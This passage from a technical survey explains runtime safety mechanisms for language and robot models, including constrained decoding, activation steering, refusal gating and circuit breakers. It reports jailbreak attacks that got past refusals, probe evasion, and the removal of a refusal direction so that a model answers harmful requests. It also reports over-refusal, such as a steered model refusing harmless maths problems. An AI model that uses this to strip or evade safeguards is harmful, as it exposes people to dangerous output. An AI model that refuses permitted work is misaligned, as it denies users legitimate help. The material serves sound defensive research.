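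Other refusals result from a flaw in the rule itself. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, simulated an electricity grid in which some lines were already overloaded and no single action could fix them all. A filter that accepted only actions leading to a fully safe grid rejected every first step, and the agent recovered in none of 21 episodes. They then changed the rule to accept any action that overloaded no new line and made no existing overload noticeably worse. With that rule, the agent recovered in all 21.

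## Restricting which tokens a model can produce

An action filter checks a finished tool call, whereas constrained decoding acts while the model is still writing it.

### From probabilities to a permitted token

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software running the model then picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities.

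Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. The builder describes the permitted outputs with a grammar (rules for building valid text) or a schema (a list of the fields that an output must contain and the type of value in each). A program compiles this description into an automaton that reads text. The software then repeats five steps for every token:

1. Look up the automaton's current state, which records what the text so far allows next.
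2. Find every token that could still lead to a valid output.
3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Pick a token and move the automaton to its next state.

Engineers call the third step token masking. Suppose the shop's refund tool accepts whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 200, each digit is one token, and the model has written `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=`. For the next token, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.90, "$" 0.06 and "2" 0.04. The schema doesn't allow a dollar sign, so the software removes that token and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.94, which gives 0.957 for "4" and 0.043 for "2".

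The model writes "4" and then "5". It now strongly favours "0", which would make the amount $450, but adding any third digit would exceed the $200 limit. The only permitted token is the closing bracket, so the refund in the call is $45.

An action filter would have blocked the $450 call and returned the reason to the agent. Masking instead produced an amount nobody asked for, without any warning. For a limit like this one, it is safer to let the grammar accept any whole number and enforce the limit with a filter.

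### Keeping the mask fast

A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one against the grammar at every step would slow generation. The check is harder for nested formats such as JSON, a common text format for structured data. JSON allows objects inside objects, so the software has to track which brackets are still open.

Outlines and XGrammar, two open-source tools, do much of this work in advance by storing a mask for each state of the automaton. *XGrammar* (2024) describes how the tool divides tokens into those it can accept or reject using only the current state and those that depend on the surrounding structure, such as open brackets. Only the second kind needs checking during generation, and the CPU does this while the GPU computes the model's next scores, so the check adds little delay.

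Preparing every mask in advance works well when the format stays the same, but an agent's tools can change with each request. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests, each with 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same grammar, but on average the software could reuse about 80% of a grammar's parts. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for these parts and computes most other masks only when they are needed. It can also leave ordinary text unconstrained until the model writes a marker that opens a tool call.

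In their tests, the new version compiled a set of tools in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, function calling took at most 6% longer than with no constraint. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the overhead is small enough that speed is rarely a reason to avoid constrained decoding.

### Valid calls with harmful arguments

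If the software is correct, every completed output has the permitted form. The second step ensures this by removing any token after which no valid output can be reached, much as a shield removes actions that lead to unavoidable failure. Only the model adds to the text, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about an environment.

The guarantee doesn't cover outputs cut off by the length limit, and a commercial service may not fully provide it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) used 115 items to compare only describing a schema in the prompt with also asking the provider to enforce it. Enforcement raised the share of outputs that passed the JSON check from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4, so builders should still validate the outputs they receive.

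A valid form also doesn't guarantee that the content is true, wise or harmless. Suppose a planted instruction leads the shop's agent to write `issue_refund(order=2077, amount=150)` for an order that belongs to another customer. The grammar accepts the call because the tool exists, both fields are present and the amount is under the limit.

For each conversation, the builder could compile a new grammar that lists only the verified customer's orders. That would block this call, but no grammar can establish whether the coffee machine arrived broken. Such questions still need a check on the meaning of the call. A format constraint can also suppress a refusal if its grammar has no option for declining.

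Tests also show that output can have the right format but the wrong content. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. Li and colleagues found that masking raised the share of correct function calls by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, from 46% to 86%, mostly by eliminating malformed calls. The remaining failures occurred even though every call it made fitted the schema.

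### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking removes invalid tokens but doesn't account for how likely the model was to write a valid continuation after each remaining token. Suppose a model starts its output with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. The grammar requires x after A and y after B. The model would write x after A 1% of the time and y after B 90% of the time.

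Masking leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged because both can lead to a valid output. The model therefore picks A 60% of the time, and masking then forces x, so 60% of outputs are Ax. Without masking, the model would write Ax with probability 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and By with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Ax should therefore make up 0.006 / 0.366, or about 1.6%, of valid outputs.

| | Ax | By | Invalid output |
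|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a constraint | 0.6% | 36% | 63.4% |
| Token masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0% |

Masking makes Ax 100 times as common as it was without the constraint. If Ax is a harmful tool call, the override has made that call much more likely.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it answered correctly about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000. Only 30% of its strings ended in 1.

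Their remedy, grammar-aligned decoding, is meant to produce the distribution in the table's last row. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without constraints, would produce a valid output. In the example, this chance is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, whereas masking in effect treats both as 1.

Nobody can calculate these chances exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible continuations. Park and colleagues estimate them with an algorithm called ASAp. It starts with every estimate at 1, which is equivalent to masking, and corrects the estimates after each sample. If the first sample is Ax, the algorithm lowers its estimate for A to 0.01, because 99% of the probability after A was on invalid continuations. The next sample then has a 0.006 / 0.406, or 1.5%, chance of starting with A. Once the algorithm has also sampled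 By, that chance becomes the correct 1.6%.

ASAp needs repeated sampling to improve on masking. Its first output is no better than with masking, and improvement can be slow because real grammars have far more than two branches. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and on some of them the distribution had barely improved by the end. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking produced 12, but on another ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to encounter each kind of error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output.

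Discarding invalid outputs and trying again also gives the right distribution, but it can take even longer. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a model for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 were valid. Their method starts with an output generated with masking, regenerates part or all of it with masking, and decides at random whether to keep the new version. The chance of keeping it depends on the probability the model assigns to each version and how often masking produces each one. In the example, the method always accepts a change from Ax to By but accepts the reverse only one time in 90. Every intermediate output is valid, so the builder can stop at any point, but each attempt requires another generation.

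Training can do that work before deployment. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to fit the model to the grammar. This improved masked outputs by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks without slowing generation.

For most tool calls, describing the format clearly in the prompt is a simpler way to reduce the distortion from masking. If the model would nearly always write a valid call anyway, masking distorts very little. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) left grammars without such a description out of their tests in *The Format Tax* because the output was incoherent.

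### Does a required format harm reasoning?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They gave models reasoning problems and compared free text with several ways of obtaining structured output. In a JSON mode, the provider ensures valid JSON, while an enforced schema also fixes the fields. These are the scores of GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Free text | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
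|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The strictest method did not give the worst results, which suggests that something other than strictness caused much of the loss. One cause was the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer. On classification tasks, where the model chooses an answer from a fixed list, JSON mode often improved the results.

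Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, the company behind Outlines, which has a commercial interest in the question. A blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, summarises his objections as poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a language model to extract the answers. The post finds his rebuttal compelling for the one model he covered, but still concludes that structured outputs can hurt performance.

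*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why restricting a model's output can reduce its performance. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can use the tokens it has already written as scratch paper. A grammar that allows only "yes" or "no" leaves no room for intermediate steps. The paper proves that a model restricted in this way cannot decide in general whether a path connects two points in a network, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different are the same. The proof covers grammars with a finite number of outputs. Allowing free text before the answer removes the limit.

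The CRANE system lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between two markers that the model writes around a formal expression. On mathematical word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 38% with CRANE, compared with 29% both when the grammar applied throughout and when the model reasoned freely with no grammar. The fully constrained answers averaged 27 tokens, and CRANE's averaged 159. Applying the grammar throughout left almost no room for reasoning, while free reasoning with no grammar produced more expressions that software couldn't read.

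When a builder switches to structured output, the prompt asks for a format and the software enforces it. Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass recovered most of the loss. Three recent closed models lost almost nothing when the prompt requested a format and the software didn't enforce it. The effect of enforcement was less predictable. GPT-5.4 nano's score on competition mathematics fell by 59 points with an enforced XML grammar, but by less than 3 without enforcement.

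*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss to how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. With the same schema, Claude Haiku lost 36 points on a task where the stronger Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing. The even stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that masking itself is harmless if the prompt, format and reasoning stay the same. Their proof is that masking divides the probability of each permitted token by the total probability of all permitted tokens, which is at most 1, so the probability of a correct, permitted answer can only stay the same or rise. On a letter-joining task, masking the final answer raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%.

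This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. In the earlier example, masking raises the probability of By from 36% to 40%, which improves accuracy if By is correct, but it also raises the probability of Ax from 0.6% to 60%. The proof also counts all of the unmasked model's invalid outputs as wrong, though an invalid output may do less harm than a valid but wrong one. For example, a malformed refund request usually fails, while a well-formed request for the wrong refund transfers money.

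Researchers also score invalid outputs differently, which explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it. Tam and colleagues used a language model to find the answer in badly formatted text, which leaves fewer errors for masking to fix. The stricter scoring suits tool calls, since a program can't run a call it can't parse.

The proof doesn't cover grammars that also restrict the reasoning, where Nguyen and colleagues say the effect can be positive or negative. Studies also disagree on whether enforcement lowers accuracy less than the request does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the request alone changed it by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Because models differ this much, an average from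 the literature is a poor guide. It is sensible to let the model reason before the constrained part begins, and then compare its accuracy with and without enforcement.

### Temporal-logic rules for robot models

Some robot models also produce tokens, each of which stands for a small movement, so software can mask movements in the same way. Suppose a gripper is 5 cm from a glass and must stay at least 2 cm away. The model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to moving forward by 1, 2 and 4 cm. Moving 4 cm would leave the gripper only 1 cm from the glass, so the software removes that option and raises the other two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6.

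The mask for a robot depends on a model of the robot's motion, because nobody knows exactly what a movement will do to a gripper and a glass, whereas a parser can compute exactly how a token changes a text. Like a safety filter, the mask also has to look ahead, and it needs a fallback action for when every movement would break the rule and Z is zero.

Robotics researchers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous quantities such as distance. It measures the margin by which a movement satisfies or breaks a rule. If the gripper's closest approach is 5 cm, it satisfies the 2 cm rule with a margin of 3 cm; at 1 cm, the margin is −1 cm. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses this measure to change a robot model's action probabilities as little as possible while reaching a required level of satisfaction.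 The paper gives a formula for the adjusted probabilities, so the robot doesn't have to search for them. The method resembles a safety filter that sends the permitted command nearest to the policy's proposal.

Other systems apply rules to whole plans. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) let users state constraints in ordinary language, then enforced them as temporal logic on the plans of robots controlled by language models. Checking a plan can catch a forbidden sequence of tasks early, but it can't show how close a robot's gripper will come to a glass.

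*STeP* (2026) keeps the rules available throughout a movement. Its planner takes spatial rules into account directly, while a monitor tracks rules about time and order. The paper compares this with a learned policy and with a planner that penalizes violations but can accept one if the rest of the plan is good enough. Both alternatives often completed the task while breaking a rule, so their safe success rates were much lower than their overall success rates.

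Training a model on the rules has a similar weakness, because the model may propose fewer violations but nothing blocks those it still proposes. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (2024), for example, trained a model to predict movements that satisfy a given formula.

Token masking also doesn't work on robot models that generate a whole continuous movement at once, using methods such as diffusion or flow matching, because they have no separate tokens to remove. *Logic-VLA* (2026) cites several 2026 papers that instead use rules to guide these methods as they generate a movement.

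## Steering a model's activations while it runs

Activation steering changes the internal vectors from which the model computes token probabilities, so it acts earlier than constrained decoding. It needs no grammar or written rule, so developers use it for behaviour that is hard to define in text, such as flattery or willingness to refuse dangerous requests.

### Finding a direction

A language model represents each token as an activation vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, producing a running total called the residual stream. Steering relies on the empirical finding that many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in this space, and that the further the vector lies along that direction, the stronger the behaviour.

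To find a direction, the builder records activations at one layer for examples that show the behaviour and for examples that don't, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two flattering answers give (3, 1) and (5, 2), which average (4, 1.5). Two frank answers give (1, 2) and (1, 1), which average (1, 1.5). The difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1, so only the first number measures flattery.

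In 2023, Turner and colleagues built directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used them to change the sentiment and topic of a model's text. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged over many pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Here h_i⁺ is the activation for the i-th example with the behaviour, h_i⁻ is the activation for its counterpart without it, and N is the number of pairs. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the answer at the end, so subtracting their activations largely removes the effect of the question's topic.

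Arditi and colleagues (2024) did the same subtraction with harmful and harmless requests to get the refusal direction. Adding it makes a model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. They concluded that a single direction governs refusal, but *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found several directions contributing to refusal.

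### Adding, removing, capping and rotating

Once the builder has a direction v, they can use it in several ways. The table applies four of them to two activations, with v = (1, 0). The amount of the behaviour in an activation h is its projection h·v, which here is the first number in h.

| Operation | Rule | Result for (3, 1) | Result for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 | h − 2v | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
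| Remove the component | h − (h·v)v | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cap at 2 | Lower h·v to 2 if it is higher | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Rotate to a right angle | Turn h away from v and keep its length | (0, 3.16) | (0, 1.41) |

Adding 2 instead of subtracting it turns (3, 1) into (5, 1). The last column shows a weakness of subtraction. The activation (1, 1) contained little of the behaviour to start with, so subtracting 2 pushed it past zero. Capping leaves that activation alone because it changes only values beyond the limit.

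The right amount to add or subtract also depends on the layer, because activations tend to grow as they pass through the model. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this problem by setting an angle instead of an amount. Many recent models rescale each activation before a layer uses it, which discards most of the information about its length. Removing the v component from (3, 1) gives (0, 1), while rotating (3, 1) to 90 degrees from v gives (0, 3.16). These become the same vector after rescaling, so the two edits are equivalent. Rotation also allows partial changes. For example, rotating (3, 1) to 45 degrees from v gives about (2.24, 2.24), which keeps some of the behaviour.

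### Steering only when a condition holds

If the software adds a vector that promotes refusal on every request, the model will also refuse harmless requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (CAST, 2024) addressed this with a method that uses a second direction to decide when to steer. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes this test as a threshold on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

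Suppose the condition vector is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.6. An activation of (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the condition vector, so steering switches on. An activation of (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.32, so the model runs as it would without the override. Ordinary requests are therefore unaffected as long as their similarity stays below the threshold.

According to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the software checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and steers every token of the answer if the condition holds. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) explain in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that checking every token would work badly because the detector also classifies text written in reply to a flagged prompt as harmful, so the override would keep triggering itself.

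In their tests, Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, refused 12% of safe requests worded to sound dangerous when it ran without steering. With refusal steering always on, it refused 86%. Steering only when a detector flagged a request brought the figure back to 12% and stopped just as many attacks as constant steering.

The detector can also flag the wrong requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. The CAST paper warns that results depend heavily on the threshold. Builders should therefore test the detector on every kind of request the system normally receives, including those unrelated to safety.

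Measuring the detector separately from the vector also helps. *PatchBench* (2026) does this by using the same refusal vector at the same strength in its conditional and unconditional versions, so any difference between them comes from the condition.

### Capping along the assistant axis

Some harmful behaviour appears when a model stops acting like an assistant and takes on another character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures this. They had three open-weight models play characters from a list of 275, including an oracle and a pirate. The assistant axis is the average activation when the model answered as itself minus the average for the fully played characters.

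In simulated conversations, help with coding and writing kept the models' activations near the assistant end. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that pressed the models about their own nature, moved them away from it. Models that had moved away didn't always misbehave, but models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues therefore set a limit on how far the model can move:

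h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis and τ is the lower limit on the activation's component along v. The method is called activation capping, although it sets a floor instead of a ceiling. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 4, the activation (3, 1) becomes (4, 1). With τ = 2, it stays at (3, 1).

They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their calibration data and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

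Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and limit by comparing scores on these same tests, which probably overstates the benefit. The jailbreaks came from an existing dataset, so nobody had adapted them to the cap.

Capping can improve a model's response without cutting off a user who needs help, as a fixed refusal might. In one replayed conversation, the uncapped Llama model encouraged a simulated user in distress to withdraw from other people and failed to recognise an emergency. The capped model kept talking to the user, suggested contact with others and identified the later messages as signs of serious distress.

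However, the floor may not suit other users. Lu and colleagues note that it lies close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so it probably adjusts many harmless ones a little. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured where Qwen3-32B's ordinary answers lie in 31 languages and found that only the English average was above the floor calibrated on English. A cap would therefore alter the model's default state in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web.

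They did not measure whether this makes the answers worse. Their steering tests suggest that the English direction works in other languages, even though the threshold doesn't transfer. In nine languages, strong steering toward the assistant end cut the rate of harmful assistance from 51% to 23%, and the English direction performed about as well as each language's own. A builder could perhaps keep one direction and calibrate a separate threshold for each language.

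### How far a model can be steered

Strengthening a steering vector usually produces more of the intended behaviour but, at some point, makes the model less capable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) selects the strongest steering that keeps lost capability within a fixed limit, then checks whether the choice holds up on new data.

Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5), for a total of 56 cases. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AIs.

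The procedure kept the data for each decision separate:

1. Build the vectors by contrastive activation addition on one set of examples.
2. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most on a second set.
3. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest effect that stays within the capability budget.
4. Freeze the choice and test it on examples that played no part in it.

The budget was an accuracy loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, science and common sense. A steering strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the budget. For example, if accuracy fell by 1 point and the interval ran from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5, the strength would pass the 3-point budget but fail the 1-point one. If no strength qualified, the procedure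 left the model unsteered.

A setting survived the final test if it still changed the behaviour and still met the budget on the new data.

| Capability budget | Cases with any steering, out of 56 | Cases that survived | Survivors as a share of steered cases | Survivors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

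At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings changed the behaviour but only nine stayed within the budget, so the difficulty was preserving capability. Raj points out that a 1-point loss is hard to rule out with a limited number of questions, so some of those failures may reflect statistical uncertainty. Raising the budget to 3 points made far more settings usable, and raising it to 5 added only three more.

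Steering had modest, consistent effects on behaviour. Across all selected settings, it moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and 12.4 on new data. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the result depends on the learned direction and not just on disturbing the activations.

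The settings chosen under the 3-point budget still harmed other abilities. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. The figure for any one case is uncertain, because the test had only 64 questions and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by 6.6%.

The behaviours themselves changed less reliably when the models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two. Raj had another language model score answers to 24 prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4:

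| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering toward refusal did not increase refusal, and steering against hallucination appeared to increase it. Nobody checked these scores against human ratings, and the sample is small. In some cases, a steered Llama 3.1 also kept writing until the length limit. Anyone planning to steer a deployed assistant should measure full answers in the form users will see, along with any ability the product depends on.

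### When steering for something else weakens refusal

Lost capability usually shows up in benchmark scores, but a change in safety can go unnoticed because a builder who steers for openness has little reason to test refusal. Li and colleagues tested refusal in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models for traits such as openness, sycophancy and claims of self-awareness, then gave them 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

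Without a template, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, the largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally weakened refusal. Other results were harder to guess from the trait's name. For example, steering toward coordination with other AIs strengthened refusal.

The geometric explanation is that a steering vector can contain a component along the refusal direction. Suppose the first number of an activation now measures refusal and the second measures openness. To make the model more open, a builder adds the steering vector (−1, 2) to the activation (3, 1), which gives (2, 3). This raises openness from 1 to 3, as intended, but also lowers refusal from 3 to 2.

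Li and colleagues tested this by comparing each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on attack success. In five of the six models, under one of the jailbreak templates, the similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in that effect between vectors. In the smallest model, it accounted for almost none.

If the overlap causes the problem, removing it should help. The builder can subtract the refusal component from the steering vector before using it:

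v_new = v − (v·r)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. In the example, (−1, 2) becomes (0, 2), and adding that to (3, 1) gives (3, 3), so the refusal component stays at 3. In the real models, this correction reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons: refusal may involve more than one direction, and later layers may recreate the removed component.

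In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of side effects, covering 67 behaviours from conciseness to the detection of harmful intent. They steered three open-weight models toward each behaviour that responded reliably. A language model then scored about 128,000 answers from each steered model on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. Steering tended to make a model either more elaborate or more terse, which affected many behaviours at once. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation.

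Side effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, as in this example. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict such cases, and the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. Similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

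The two groups measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks, and their strongest results come from one attack template. Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline requests, using many more vectors and different models. Removing the refusal component helped only a little, which suggests that overlap at one layer is only part of the cause.

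Comparing a steering vector with the direction a later layer uses to detect refusal can miss the steering's effect, because the layers in between can change the vector. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the later layer detects refusal along (0, 1). The two vectors are at right angles, so their similarity is zero. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.5, −1), the steering lowers the refusal value at the later layer by 1.

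Ong and colleagues use this idea to forecast side effects. From unsteered text, they learn a linear map W that approximates what the intermediate layers do, and a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is (Wv)·r. For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was less useful for predicting size, which a behaviour's average sensitivity to steering predicted better.

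The forecast is wrong in at least a fifth of cases, so it can't replace testing, but it can help a builder decide which of the 67 behaviours to test first. For refusal, the safe course is to rerun the safety tests with steering switched on, whatever the overlap with the refusal direction. Strong overlap is a warning, but a lack of overlap doesn't show that refusal is unaffected.

### How well refusal steering resists attack

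An override can also be designed to make a model refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan built a gate that scores each prompt with a linear probe and, if the probe detects harm, adds the refusal direction throughout the answer. Their main test model, Falcon-Mamba, carries information from earlier text forward in a running state instead of retrieving it through attention, as most language models do.

On 200 harmful requests per attack type, the gate reduced attack success as follows:

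| Attack type | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the opening words of the answer | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona roleplay | 81.5% | 30.0% |

The gate also reduced the success rate of the first type of attack from 98% to 14% on Mistral 7B and from 25% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B. It did not reduce the success rate of persona roleplay on Mistral.

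When Bosco and Srinivasan computed the steering direction from the residual stream, applying it at the strength they needed made the models produce repetitive nonsense. A direction computed from a layer's own output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream, worked properly. Where they applied a good direction made no clear difference.

Incoherent output also distorted a comparison. Their version of CAST, which used the residual stream, appeared to have a 100% attack success rate because the automatic judge counted broken text as harmful compliance. Only about a tenth of its answers were coherent. Evaluations of steering therefore need to check that the text is readable as well as score its safety.

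Bosco and Srinivasan tested the gate harder than most steering defences are tested, by letting an attacker optimise prompts against it. In one test on Falcon-Mamba, the probe detected all 100 optimised prompts, and 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 15% without the gate. On a transformer, optimising against the complete system raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. The probe was the weak point, because the model isn't steered when the probe misses an attack. On RWKV-6, a third kind of model, one widely known jailbreak template evaded the probe every time without any optimisation.

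The probe's false alarms depended on its training data. When that data contained only plain harmful and harmless requests, the probe learned to recognise jailbreak templates instead of harmful content. On both transformers, it flagged every harmless request inside a template. Adding such requests to the harmless training examples fixed this in most models, but not at one of the two layer types in Zamba2, a hybrid model.

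Bosco and Srinivasan report that their gate only matches a much simpler override, which uses the same probe and returns a fixed refusal message whenever it fires. On a difficult set of harmless requests, the two wrongly refused 46.3% and 47.5%. The steering itself added no protection, so a builder who only wants refusals can skip it and avoid calibrating the vector. Steering is easier to justify when the system should keep answering, but differently, as in the capped conversation with the distressed user.

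The paper's main contribution is a way to reuse a direction learned in a well-studied model in an unfamiliar one. A single rotation could align the activations of the two architectures. When few labelled examples were available for the new model, a direction carried over from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for a direction learned from those examples alone. Both were set to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

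### Who can steer a model

Steering requires access to a model's activations. The company that runs the model has this access, and so does anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open model. A customer who only exchanges text with a hosted model normally doesn't, so they can't add a steering vector or remove the provider's. Steering a hosted model can therefore meet Anderson's condition that users must not be able to tamper with the mechanism.

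The person running an open model controls the steering, including its sign, so they can use a vector that reduces sycophancy to increase it instead. Raj measured both directions for this reason. Steering can also weaken or strengthen refusal. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.5% to about half.

They acknowledge that their method for locating refusal in a new architecture would help attackers as much as defenders. They consider the added risk fairly small for ordinary transformers, because people already strip refusals from open models and share the "uncensored" versions. The risk is greater for newer architectures, which don't yet have established tools for this.

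## Rerouting harmful representations

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs, whereas representation rerouting changes the weights once, and the changed weights then disrupt harmful answers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a form of circuit breaking.

Most safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves it able to write the harmful answer, so an attacker only needs a prompt that gets past the refusal. Training a model on known attacks often protects poorly against new ones. Zou and colleagues argue that although attack prompts vary endlessly, the internal states that produce a harmful answer don't depend on the prompt. If training makes those states unusable, the defence doesn't have to recognise the attack. The defence also has a chance to interrupt the answer at every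 token, so an attacker has to keep control throughout.

### Training against a frozen copy

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and provides a record of the original states. The other has an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, and training changes only the adapter.

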